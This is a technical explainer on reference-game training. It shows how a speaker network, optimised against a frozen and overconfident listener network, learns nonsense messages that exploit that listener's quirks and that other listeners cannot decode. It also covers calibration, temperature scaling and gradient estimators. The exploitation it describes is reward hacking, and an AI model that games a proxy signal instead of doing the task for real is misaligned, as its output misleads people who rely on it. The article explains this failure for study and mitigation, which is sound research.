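# How speakers exploit overconfident listener models during training, and the niche conventions that result

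## Reference games and how a speaker is trained against a listener

A reference game is a communication task for two players, a speaker and a listener. Both see the same small set of images, but only the speaker knows which one is the target. The speaker describes the target in words, the listener picks an image based on the description, and the pair succeeds if that image is the target. Psychologists have run such games with people since the 1960s, and the philosopher David Lewis analysed the wider family of signalling games in a 1969 book on convention. In artificial intelligence, the game is also a training method. One neural network acts as the speaker and another as the listener, and training rewards the speaker whenever the listener picks the target.

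People are the best judges of whether a description works, but their judgements are expensive to collect, so researchers train speakers against a listener network, which can score as many messages as the training needs. What a speaker learns this way can carry over to games with people. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a speaker entirely in simulated games between models. When it then played with human listeners, its messages became up to 41% shorter over the course of a game while the listeners' success rate rose.

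The weakness of this method is that the speaker learns to send messages that work for one particular listener network. Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners!*, traced a failure of the method to listeners that are highly confident about messages unlike anything in their training. The speaker learns to send such messages, which other listeners cannot decode.

### One game, worked through

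Suppose the target image is a red circle and the other images, called distractors, are a red square and a blue circle. "The red shape" also fits the red square, so a listener who takes it literally has even odds of picking the wrong image. "The circle" has the same problem because it also fits the blue circle. "The red circle" fits only the target. If the square were green, "the red shape" would be enough, so the right description depends on the distractors. An ordinary captioning model is trained to reproduce descriptions of single images, without distractors, so its training doesn't favor descriptions that rule them out.

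The listener that Wang and colleagues use has two parts. An image encoder, f, turns each image into a list of numbers (its embedding), and a message encoder, g, does the same for the message. The dot product of the two lists, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, gives each image a score. The listener then turns the scores into probabilities:

L(t | u) ∝ exp( f(i_t) · g(u) )

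Here u is the message and i_t is image number t. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each exponential by the sum of the exponentials over all the images makes the probabilities add up to one. The listener learns f and g beforehand from pairs of target images and descriptions.

The speaker sees all three images, knows the target and produces a message û. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

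−log L(t | û)

with the natural logarithm. The loss is zero when the listener puts all its probability on the target, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Suppose that "the red circle" gives the three images scores of 4, 1 and 1. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 2.7, which add up to 60.0, so the listener's probability for the target is 54.6 / 60.0, or 0.91. The speaker's loss is −log 0.91, about 0.09. The table compares this message with three others, all with invented scores. Its last column gives the entropy, which measures the listener's uncertainty and is explained later.

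| Message | Scores (red circle, red square, blue circle) | Probability of the target | Speaker's loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the red circle" | 4, 1, 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| "the red shape" | 3, 3, 0 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Nonsense that leaves the listener undecided | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Nonsense that happens to favour the target | 6, 0, 0 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.03 |

The last row shows the method's weakness, which is that the loss depends on the message only through the probability the listener assigns to the target. The loss has no term for whether the message is true or in English, so a nonsense string scores better than "the red circle" if it makes the listener assign the target a higher probability.

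### Which listener, and how to read its probabilities

Wang and colleagues train the listener on ordinary descriptions, freeze it, and then train the speaker against it. Words keep the meanings the listener learned from its data, and only the speaker adapts. Other systems let the listener keep learning. The method in *Emergent Natural Language with Communication Games for Improving Image Captioning Capabilities* (2025) minimises a speaker loss and a listener loss together, with the listener's probability for the target as the reward, so each network adapts to the other. *EmCom-Diffusion* (2026) also describes joint training, with messages of eight symbols from a vocabulary of 256, none of which has an ordinary meaning to lose.

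The training listener is the one whose probabilities supply the reward. High accuracy with it is weak evidence that a message is clear, because the speaker may only have learned that network's quirks. Researchers therefore also test the speaker on a held-out listener, which is trained separately and not used to train the speaker. How much this test proves depends on how different the held-out listener is from the training listener. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, trained several speakers against fixed listeners and tested them on a different model and on people. Their most successful speaker raised human accuracy from 75.2% to 86.0%. Another raised the held-out model's accuracy from 46% to 52%, but human accuracy fell slightly, from 75.2% to 73.9%, so a gain with a held-out model did not guarantee a gain with people.

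Accuracy also has to be compared with chance, the rate that guessing would achieve. With three images, chance is 33%, so a held-out listener that scores 33% is getting nothing useful from the messages. The game in *EmCom-Diffusion* has 128 candidates, which puts chance below 1%, so a listener that scored 33% there would be getting a lot of useful information from the messages.

Confidence is the highest probability that a listener gives to any image. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are across all the images. It is the sum of −p log p over the images, where p is each image's probability. For three images, it ranges from zero, when one image has all the probability, to log 3, about 1.10, when each has a third. Wang and colleagues use entropy to measure a listener's uncertainty. Neither number shows whether the listener is right or had any grounds for its answer. In the last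 row of the table, for example, the listener is 99.5% confident about a meaningless string.

*CALIBER* (2026) defines a calibrated model as one that is correct with probability p on the predictions to which it gives confidence p. If a listener interprets 100 messages with confidence 0.9 each, it should get about 90 right; if it gets only 60 right, it is overconfident. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains step by step. It is computed by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. For example, if 80 of 100 messages fall in a bin with average confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.90, and the other 20 fall in a bin where both are 0.60, the error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0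 = 0.04.

A model that reports its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer has a low calibration error, as *CALIBER* points out, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Calibration error also depends on the messages used to measure it, so the same listener can be well calibrated on descriptions like those in its training data and badly overconfident on unfamiliar ones.

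### From reasoning about a listener to speaking by habit

The speaker's loss comes from a theory of human conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice held that speakers try to be as informative as the occasion requires, and that listeners rely on this to work out what a speaker meant. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games*, expressed this idea as a mathematical model. The model's speaker chooses among the words that are true of an object and favours those that fit fewer objects. To test the model, they showed people three objects and asked one group to bet on the word a speaker would use, and another to bet on the object a speaker had in mind. The model's predictions correlated with the first group's average bets at 0.98. For the second group, the correlation was 0.99 once the model accounted for which objects people already expected a speaker to mention.

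Models of this family are called Rational Speech Act models. They start from an imaginary literal listener, who takes every word at face value, and a speaker who chooses what to say by predicting how that listener will interpret it. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) gives an example with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, in which the speaker may use one word. If the target is the blue circle, "blue" gives the literal listener a 50% chance of finding it and "circle" gives 100%. In the simplest version, the speaker therefore says "circle" twice as often as "blue". A more sophisticated listener who hears "blue" can reason that a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle", and so assigns the blue square a probability of 0.6.

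Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, define the speaker's utility as the logarithm of the literal listener's probability for the intended meaning. The negative of this utility is the loss −log L(t | u). A trained speaker minimizes this loss during training, whereas a Rational Speech Act speaker compares the possible messages each time it speaks. A realistic vocabulary allows far too many messages to compare, since 1,400 words make more than 2.7 billion three-word strings. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, counts scale among the framework's main open problems.

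One way around this is to sample captions. The speaker in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (Andreas and Klein, 2016) drew 100 candidates from a captioning model and chose among them mainly by how well a neural listener could identify the right scene from each one. People who read its captions picked the right scene out of two 81% of the time, compared with 69% for an earlier method. Andreas and Klein warned that optimising directly against a learned listener might produce sentences that draw exactly the right response but "no longer bear any resemblance to human language use". To guard against this, they also gave some weight to how likely the captioning model was to produce each sentence, and a very small weight was enough to keep the captions fluent.

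Wright and Suhr still need a safeguard of this kind, so they penalize the speaker for departing from its starting model. When they removed the penalty from one speaker, rewards rose late in training, but the messages shrank to one or two tokens (words or pieces of words) and overall performance fell.

Andreas and Klein also tried to remove the sampling by training a second network to imitate the captions their speaker had chosen. This network scored 69% on their development scenes, compared with 66% for plain captioning and 83% for the full procedure. White, Mu and Goodman (2020), in *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, had more success by training the speaker on the listener's response instead of on examples. They use "amortizing" to mean doing this reasoning in advance, and proposed that people, too, may turn slow reasoning about listeners into habits of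 speech.

White and colleagues' speaker has a fixed internal listener. At each training step, the speaker produces a message, the internal listener assigns a probability to the target, and the training algorithm adjusts the speaker to lower −log L(t | û) plus a small penalty for length. The speaker never compares alternative messages, in training or afterwards. Because the internal listener is a neural network, the algorithm can trace the loss back through it to work out how each word should change. White and colleagues also trained a speaker that learned only whether the listener had chosen correctly. It did no better than plain captioning on one dataset and failed to learn on the other, so access to the listener's inner workings made a large difference in these experiments.

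The first dataset, ShapeWorld, is artificial. It has 76,000 games of three images, each showing a single coloured shape, and descriptions from a vocabulary of 15 words. The second, Colors, comes from human players. For *Colors in Context*, Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues (2017) paired people online and had one tell the other which of three colour patches was the target. They collected 53,365 messages over 948 complete games. Listeners picked the right patch 97% of the time when the colours were far apart and 83% when all three were close. White and colleagues used a vocabulary of roughly 1,400 words from this dataset.

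White and colleagues divided each training set into thirds to guard against a speaker that suited only its own listener. The speaker and its internal listener learned from the first third. The second third was for a validation listener, whose accuracy determined when to stop training. The last third was for the evaluation listeners, nine for ShapeWorld and one for Colors, which provided the final scores.

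On Colors, the new speaker reached 94% accuracy with the held-out evaluation listener, the best result of any speaker tested. A captioning speaker that ignored the distractors reached 67% on Colors and 73% on ShapeWorld. On ShapeWorld, the new speaker matched the sampling method's accuracy and was much faster. It also used longer messages when both colour and shape were needed to identify the target.

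The new speaker's messages were less like English than those of the captioning speakers or the sampling method. White and colleagues measured this with a language model trained on the human messages in Colors, which gave the new speaker's words lower probability. They called this language drift, and could not tell whether the messages were merely unconventional or would be hard for people to understand. They did conclude that the language was not overfit to the internal listener, because listeners trained on separate data could decode it.

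That conclusion is reasonable for the listeners tested, but for Colors it rests on a single network trained on another part of the same corpus, with no human listeners. That network was more accurate with the sampling method's messages than with the human players' messages, which suggests that its accuracy is an imperfect guide to what people find clear.

In ShapeWorld, the new speaker sometimes produced just "blue", although the training descriptions always had the form "blue shape". Its accuracy with the nine evaluation listeners stayed high, so listeners outside training can still interpret an unfamiliar message. But a 15-word vocabulary limits how far a speaker can depart from the training descriptions. When Wang and colleagues gave a speaker about 51,000 tokens to choose from, held-out listeners could no longer interpret its messages.

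## Why a listener is confident about messages it has never seen

A speaker can exploit only the confidence that its training listener already has. Some of that confidence comes from the formula that turns scores into probabilities, and the rest from the listener's own training.

### The listener cannot reject a message

Because the listener's probabilities add up to one over the images in the game, it has no further option for "this message means nothing".

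Suppose a string of unrelated tokens happens to give the three images scores of 6, 1 and 1. The listener is then about 99% confident in the first image, and no step of the calculation checks whether the string describes anything.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, so scores of −4, −9 and −9 also give 99%, even though such low scores might suggest that the message fits none of the images. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects researchers' warnings about this formula, the softmax. In one, from a 2019 conference talk, Florian Wilhelm points out that a softmax network cannot output "I'm completely uncertain about the outcome".

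The closest the listener can come to rejecting a message is to split its probability evenly, with a third on each image. A vague but meaningful message such as "the shape" would produce the same split, so an even split doesn't show that a message is nonsense. Splitting evenly on nonsense would still steer the speaker away from it, because the speaker's loss would be 1.10, compared with 0.09 for "the red circle" in the earlier example.

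However, an even split occurs only when all the images have equal scores. The difference between two images' scores is the dot product of the message's embedding with the difference between the two image embeddings, so the message's embedding must be zero or at right angles to every such difference between image embeddings. An arbitrary embedding will rarely meet either condition, so the listener will usually favour some image. How strongly it does so depends partly on how long the embeddings are, and lengthening them is one way to lower the listener's training loss.

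### Why training widens the gaps between scores

The standard loss for training a listener on captions has the same form as the speaker's loss. If the target's score is 3 points above both distractors, the loss is 0.095. The loss falls to 0.013 with a lead of 5 points and to 0.0001 with a lead of 10 points. The listener picks the right image in all three cases, but training keeps pushing the scores apart because the loss never reaches zero.

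*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes this effect in classifiers, networks that sort inputs into fixed classes. Once a classifier gets almost all of its training examples right, it can lower its loss further by becoming more confident. The paper compares an older 5-layer network with a newer 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The expected calibration error was 4.85% for the older network and 16.53% for the newer one, whose confidence was well above its accuracy. In another 110-layer network, the error rate on test photographs fell from 29% to 27% late in training, but the loss on them rose because the network's probabilities got worse.

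Larger networks were worse calibrated in these experiments, but Guo and colleagues did not claim that size was the cause. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) cites later theoretical results in which calibration does not worsen steadily with size. It also reports that language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text, and that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning can undo this.

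Recent classifiers still score one class far above the others. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median top probability above 0.99999 on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes. Such confidence would be justified if nearly every answer were right, so the figure alone doesn't show overconfidence.

A listener's training captions also don't teach it to be uncertain about meaningless messages. A caption that fits two images can teach the listener to split its probability between them. But every training caption means something, so the listener is never trained to spread its probability evenly when given a meaningless string.

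Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, filled half of each training batch with generated images that mixed features of different classes, and trained the network to assign equal probability to every class for these images. A CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on noise images fell from 86% to 16%, where an even split would be 10%. Its error rate on ordinary images rose from 5.8% to 7.5%. The drop in confidence suggests that overconfidence is partly due to the lack of such examples in ordinary training.

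### Words that never appeared in training

Wang and colleagues gave one listener a vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens but trained it on captions that use only 15 words. The listener's message encoder first looks up an embedding of 512 numbers for each token. A recurrent network then reads these embeddings in order and combines them into a single embedding for the message.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explain that in many language models with separate embeddings for reading and producing tokens, the embeddings of tokens that never appear in training stay at their initial values, unless training includes weight decay, which steadily pulls the network's parameters towards zero. A listener only reads tokens, so the same reasoning should hold for it.

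If so, almost all of the 51,000 tokens keep their initial random embeddings, and the trained layers process these the same way they process the embeddings of colour and shape words. This is an inference, since Wang and colleagues did not examine the embeddings. They did find that listeners with different random initialisations and different training data agreed on familiar messages but diverged on unfamiliar ones, as we would expect if the unfamiliar tokens' embeddings were still random.

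Weight decay would shrink a listener's embeddings of unseen words toward zero. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) reports an audit of open language models that found near-zero token embeddings in 67 of the 190 models with separate embeddings and in none of the 101 with shared ones. In a listener, this shrinkage would make unseen words nearly interchangeable and leave the speaker with fewer distinct nonsense messages. The listener could still be confident about those messages, because a recurrent network can produce a non-zero message embedding from inputs of zero.

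Children tend to attach a new word to an object they have no name for, a habit that psychologists call mutual exclusivity. According to *Deep daxes* (2020), standard neural networks tend to do the opposite and associate a new word with a frequent, familiar meaning, even when mutual exclusivity would improve their performance. *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks* (2019) likewise describes models that map rare examples to frequent ones. These networks don't respond more cautiously when a word is new, and there is no obvious reason why a listener trained only on captions would differ.

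### How confident classifiers are on unfamiliar inputs

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a common type of classifier, become extremely confident on inputs far enough from their training data. The units of a ReLU network pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The network therefore divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region, each score changes at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line.

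If an input keeps growing in one direction, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the gap between one score and the rest grows steadily and confidence approaches 100%, except in unusual cases where the leading scores grow at the same rate. For example, suppose two scores are 2α + 1 and α, where α is the factor by which the input has grown. The gap between them is α + 1, so confidence is 88% when α is 1 and 99.998% when α is 10.

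This proof doesn't directly cover the listener, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit, and a message has at most ten tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Wang and colleagues' message encoder is also a different type of network from the kind the proof covers. Pixel values have limits too, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, so their experiments on ordinary-sized images are a better guide to what a listener might do.

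These experiments measured average confidence on blurred noise, then searched for small changes to each noise image that would raise the classifier's confidence. The changed images still looked nothing like the training data.

| Training images | Confidence on familiar images | On noise | On noise after the search | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99% | 46% | 100% | 10% |
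| House numbers (SVHN) | 98% | 72% | 100% | 10% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 95% | 83% | 100% | 10% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 75% | 61% | 100% | 1% |

Confidence on plain noise varied widely, but a search for noise that raised confidence brought it to 100% for every classifier. Training the CIFAR-10 classifier to spread its probabilities evenly across classes when shown noise cut its confidence on plain noise to 10%, but a search could still raise it to 98.5%. Confidence on the searched noise fell, to 11%, only when Hein and colleagues included a search in the training. Even then, the classifier's confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, none of which belonged to its classes, was 76%.

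Tang and colleagues found a similar spread in 2026. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 77% to 86% confidence on four sets of unrelated images, but their digit classifier averaged 11% on noise, close to an even split across the ten digits.

There is also evidence that networks tend to become more cautious as inputs become less familiar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets of images and text in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. As the inputs moved further from the training data, the predictions usually drifted towards the best constant answer, the one a network would give if it had to ignore its input. For a listener whose targets appear equally often in each position, that answer gives every position the same probability.

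Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the networks' internal signals. Trained layers respond most strongly to patterns from the training data, so the signal from an unfamiliar input weakens as it passes through them. The output then comes mainly from terms that don't depend on the input. If this happened in a listener's message encoder, nonsense messages would usually produce similar scores for all the images.

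But the pattern failed for images that Kang and colleagues had altered to mislead a digit classifier. These images produced stronger internal signals than ordinary digits, and the classifier's predictions moved further from the cautious answer.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because a listener can be unsure about most nonsense but highly confident about some of it. A vocabulary of 51,000 tokens allows about 10^47 strings of ten tokens. If the listener were confident about only one in a billion of them, it would still be confident about roughly 10^38 strings. The average response to nonsense is therefore a poor guide to how safe a listener is to train against, since the speaker's training favours the messages that produce the highest confidence. Wang and colleagues' entropy measurements, described later, show how a listener responded to messages that a speaker had learned to send.

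### Calibration on familiar messages and doubt about unfamiliar ones

A listener can have very different calibration errors on familiar and unfamiliar messages. Suppose it interprets 1,000 ordinary captions. On 900 of them, its average confidence is 0.98 and its accuracy is 0.96. On the other 100, its average confidence is 0.70 and its accuracy is 0.65. The expected calibration error is the weighted average of the two gaps between confidence and accuracy. Here it is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.023, which most researchers would consider good.

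Suppose the same listener now receives 1,000 nonsense strings, each in a three-image game with a randomly chosen target, and its confidence is 0.98 every time. The strings carry no information about the targets, so the listener is right about a third of the time. Its expected calibration error is therefore about 0.65, which the test on captions did not reveal.

A calibration test on the trained speaker's own messages can be even more misleading. The speaker has learned to send strings that lead the training listener to the right image, so the listener is confident and usually right about them. Its calibration error is then low even if a held-out listener could only guess, so a low error during the speaker's training is no evidence that other listeners could interpret the messages.

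A listener that is safe to train against needs accurate confidence on familiar messages and must spread probability almost evenly across possible meanings when it has no basis for interpreting a message. A repair that makes its confidence accurate on familiar messages may do little to even out those probabilities.

### What temperature scaling can and cannot repair

Temperature scaling, a standard way to correct overconfidence after training, divides every score by the same number, the temperature T, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps between the scores and makes the probabilities more even. The top-scoring image stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Researchers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled examples that the network did not train on.

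This works very well on familiar inputs. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the 110-layer network's calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. But they assumed that the examples used to choose the temperature came from the same distribution as the network's later inputs. A temperature chosen on captions reflects how overconfident the listener is about captions, not about nonsense.

Temperature scaling can even increase confidence. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the network gets every example in the calibration set right, the best temperature approaches zero, which pushes confidence towards 100%. This can easily happen by luck when the set is small. For example, a listener with 92% accuracy has about a 19% chance of getting all 20 captions right in a set of 20. Researchers can prevent this by not allowing temperatures below 1.

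The more basic limitation is clearest in a game with two images. The target's probability is then

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where d is the target's score minus the distractor's. Suppose that d is 3 for "the red circle" and 5 for a nonsense string.

| Temperature | Probability of the target, "the red circle" | Probability of the target, nonsense | Nonsense's advantage in speaker's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
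| 1 | 0.953 | 0.993 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.818 | 0.924 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.646 | 0.731 | 0.12 |

Changing the temperature changes every probability, but the nonsense string always has the higher one because its d is larger. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) notes that temperature scaling never changes the ranking when there are two options. The speaker's best message is therefore the same before and after the repair. In this example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 triples the advantage of nonsense over English, because the listener is no longer so close to certain about both messages.

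With three or more images, changing the temperature can change the confidence ranking. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives an example with scores of −2, −3 and −3 for one input and 0, −0.1 and −3 for another. The network is more confident about the first input at a temperature of 1 (0.576 to 0.512), but about the second at a temperature of 3 (0.428 to 0.411). *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) has a similar example with four classes, in which three images change places in the ranking as the temperature changes.

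These reversals depend on how the scores are spread among the candidates, not on whether the input is familiar, so they could favour English in one game and nonsense in the next. If the nonsense gives the target a larger lead over every distractor than the English does, the target's probability is higher for the nonsense at any temperature. For example, if the nonsense string has scores of 6, 1 and 1 and "the red circle" has scores of 4, 1 and 1, the target's probability at a temperature of 3 is 0.73 for the nonsense and 0.58 for the English.

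A very high temperature could make the listener unsure about the nonsense, but also about everything else. Lowering its confidence on the nonsense to 40% takes a temperature of about 17, at which its confidence on "the red circle" is only 37%.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found the same limitation in classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is low. These classifiers need to rank their likely mistakes below their likely successes. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of three different networks but barely helped them decide when to decline. Methods that changed the ranking did better, and the largest gains came from averaging five separately trained networks.

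## How the speaker's training finds messages that only one listener understands

A listener's confidence about nonsense messages does no harm until a speaker sends them. The speaker learns to send them by repeating a short training step tens of thousands of times, although no part of that step specifically searches for nonsense.

### One training step

Each training step begins with a game of three images, one of which is the target. In the speaker that Wang and colleagues trained, an image encoder turns the images into embeddings, which set the starting state of a recurrent network. The network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the speaker samples one token from those probabilities. The network then updates the probabilities based on that token, and the process repeats for up to ten tokens. The frozen listener scores the message, and the training algorithm adjusts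 the speaker's parameters to lower the loss, −log L(t | û).

Wang and colleagues go through 15,000 games 100 times, processing 32 games at a time. With one message per game on each pass, training involves 1.5 million messages and about 47,000 adjustments.

Adjusting the speaker is difficult because it chooses whole tokens. The listener's probabilities change smoothly with the embeddings it reads, so the algorithm can calculate how a small change in an embedding would affect the loss. But raising the speaker's probability of "red" from 0.50 to 0.51 usually leaves the drawn token and the loss the same, and when the token does change, the loss jumps, so the algorithm has no slope to follow. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019) names two dominant ways around this in research on networks that develop languages: Gumbel-softmax, which traces the loss back through the listener,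 and REINFORCE, which uses only the reward.

### Tracing the loss back through the listener

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, separate the randomness of the draw from the probabilities. For each token k, the computer picks a random number u_k between 0 and 1, turns it into noise, g_k = −log(−log u_k), and adds the noise to the logarithm of the token's probability, p_k. The speaker sends the token with the highest total. This procedure picks each token with exactly the right probability. Putting the same totals through a softmax with a temperature τ gives each token a share in a blend:

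y_k = exp( (log p_k + g_k) / τ ) / Σ_j exp( (log p_j + g_j) / τ )

The shares change smoothly with the probabilities, so the algorithm now has a slope to follow.

The speaker could send the blend, but a blend can carry much more information than a word. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, found that success fell by up to 20% when networks trained on blends had to use real tokens. The "straight-through" version avoids this problem because the listener reads only the winning token, though the algorithm calculates the adjustment as if the listener had read the blend. White and colleagues used this version with a temperature of 1.

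The resulting direction is only approximate. A lower temperature makes it less biased but noisier, as *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) explains. Havrylov and Titov checked how much the bias mattered in their game, in which the speaker and listener learn together. After 400 updates, the estimated direction was within 90 degrees of the true one more than 99% of the time, which is close enough for training to make progress.

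This method lets the speaker learn about tokens it didn't send. Suppose the target is red and the vocabulary has three tokens, "red", "blue" and "invoice", to which the speaker gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The random numbers are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, so "blue" wins and the listener reads it. The algorithm then calculates how the loss would change if each token had a slightly larger share in the message. "Invoice" never appeared in the listener's training, but its random embedding happens to raise the target's probability, so a larger share of it would lower the loss.

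| Token | Probability | Log probability plus noise | Share in the blend | Slope of the loss | Change to the token's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 0.5 | −0.88 | 0.20 | −0.1 | +0.08 |
| "blue" | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.66 | +0.6 | −0.19 |
| "invoice" | 0.2 | −1.24 | 0.14 | −0.4 | +0.10 |

The slopes are invented, and the last column is calculated from them. Each token's change is its share multiplied by the difference between the share-weighted average slope and its own slope. "Invoice" gets the largest increase even though the speaker did not send it.

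With the full vocabulary, a single message gives the algorithm a slope for each of 51,000 tokens in each of ten positions, or about half a million slopes. White and colleagues call this "word-by-word supervision". It helps the speaker find good words quickly, and it helps just as much with finding tokens that the listener misreads in a useful way. However, a token with a tiny share in the blend gets only a tiny change, however good its slope, so the speaker still depends on chance to start using new tokens.

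### Trial and error with the reward alone

REINFORCE treats the listener as a closed box that returns a number. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule for changing each parameter w of a network:

Δw = α (r − b) × ∂ log p / ∂w

Here p is the probability of the output the network produced, r is the reward, α sets the size of the change, and b is a baseline, often a running average of past rewards. The rule makes all of a message's tokens more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if its reward is below it. Every part of the network receives the same reward, so a good token in a bad message becomes less likely along with the rest. Williams proved that these changes still raise the expected reward on average.

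In the three-token example, suppose "blue" earns a reward of 0 against a baseline of 0.5. With α equal to 1, the score of "blue" falls by 0.35, while "red" gains 0.25 and "invoice" 0.10. The reward shows only that "blue" was a bad choice, so the algorithm raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to their existing probabilities. Only sending "invoice" would reveal how the listener responds to it.

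This makes REINFORCE slower. Jang and colleagues note that its estimates are unbiased but vary widely from one sample to the next, and vary more as the number of possible outputs grows. In Havrylov and Titov's game, which had a vocabulary of 10,000 symbols, REINFORCE usually took five times as many updates as the straight-through method. It did better only when messages were one symbol long.

White and colleagues used REINFORCE to train the speaker that failed to learn on Colors. Unlike their main speaker, it had no access to the slopes and received a reward of 1 or 0 depending on whether the listener's top choice was right. They also tried sampling the listener's choice from its probabilities, but this made training noisier and the results worse.

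If "the red circle" gives the target a probability of 0.91 and a nonsense string gives it 0.995, both earn the all-or-nothing reward of 1, so this reward does not push the speaker to switch from English to nonsense. The loss −log L does, because it keeps falling as the target's probability rises. But the all-or-nothing reward does not stop the speaker from settling on nonsense if it happens to find the nonsense first, since that also earns a reward of 1.

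### Why the search settles on nonsense

Suppose the listener gives the target a probability of 95% given a correct description and 99% given a certain nonsense string. The speaker's loss is −log 0.95, or 0.051, for the description and −log 0.99, or 0.010, for the nonsense, so training favours the nonsense.

This matters only if the speaker finds such a string. If 2% of nonsense strings make the listener this confident in the target, 1,000 random strings will include 20 of them on average, and the chance that they include none is 0.98^1000, about two in a billion.

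The 2% is an assumption. Wang and colleagues tested the listener on nonsense strings from a speaker that had already learned to exploit a listener, so their measurements don't show how common such strings are among random ones. The table gives the chance of finding at least one for other percentages and search sizes.

| Share of nonsense strings that work | 5 strings | 1,000 strings | 1.5 million strings |
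|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 10% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0005% | 0.1% | 78% |

The last column uses 1.5 million tries, the number of messages in Wang and colleagues' training. Those messages are spread over 15,000 games, so the speaker gets fewer tries at each one. But random sampling is a poor search method, and a speaker that follows the gradient should need far fewer tries.

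The smaller number of possible messages doesn't by itself explain why the small vocabulary is safer. Fifteen tokens still allow about 6 × 10^11 ten-token messages, compared with 10^47 for the large vocabulary. If only one in a billion of these 6 × 10^11 messages misled the listener in a useful way, there would still be almost 600 of them.

What the tokens mean to the listener matters more. With 15 tokens, the listener has learned all of them from captions, as has any other listener trained on similar data. Both will probably interpret even an odd string such as "blue blue circle" in much the same way. With 51,000 tokens, almost none have a learned meaning. A speaker that starts with roughly equal probabilities for all of them would use any of the 15 familiar tokens in only about one message in 340.

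Such a speaker starts out producing nonsense, and training may never compare that nonsense with English. Each adjustment slightly changes the messages the speaker already sends, so it can progress from nonsense that the listener decodes badly to nonsense that the listener decodes well. Switching to English at that point would raise the speaker's loss by 0.041.

That difference is small, which may explain why Andreas and Klein needed to give so little weight to a sentence's probability under a captioning model. If a captioning model gives each token of a ten-token nonsense string a probability of 1 in 51,000, the string's log probability is about −108. For an English caption with a probability of 1 in 1,000, it is about −7. A weight of just 0.001 on log probability would lower the nonsense string's score by 0.10 more than the caption's, which is more than enough to cancel the nonsense string's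 advantage.

### Why the code works on new images but not with another listener

Wang and colleagues' large-vocabulary speaker succeeded in 94% of new games with its training listener, so it had not merely memorised a lucky string for each training game. Yet held-out listeners did little better than chance. The listener's formula explains how both can happen.

The listener embeds each message without using the images, so a string with an embedding similar to that of "the red circle" will select a red circle in any game.

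Suppose that image embeddings have two numbers, one for colour (1 for red, −1 for blue) and one for shape (1 for a circle, −1 for a square). A red circle is (1, 1), a red square is (1, −1) and a blue circle is (−1, 1). If the embedding of "the red circle" is (2, 2), the three images score 4, 0 and 0, and the probability of the target, the red circle, is 0.965. If a nonsense string has the embedding (3, 3), the scores are 6, 0 and 0, and the probability rises to 0.995.

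Another image, of a smaller red circle, might have the embedding (0.9, 1.1), which also scores 6 with the nonsense string. A blue square scores −6. The string so far works as a synonym for "the red circle", and a speaker that learns one such string for each combination of colour and shape has a complete private vocabulary.

Image classifiers have a comparable weakness. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) mention a "universal perturbation", a fixed pattern of changes that misleads a classifier on many images.

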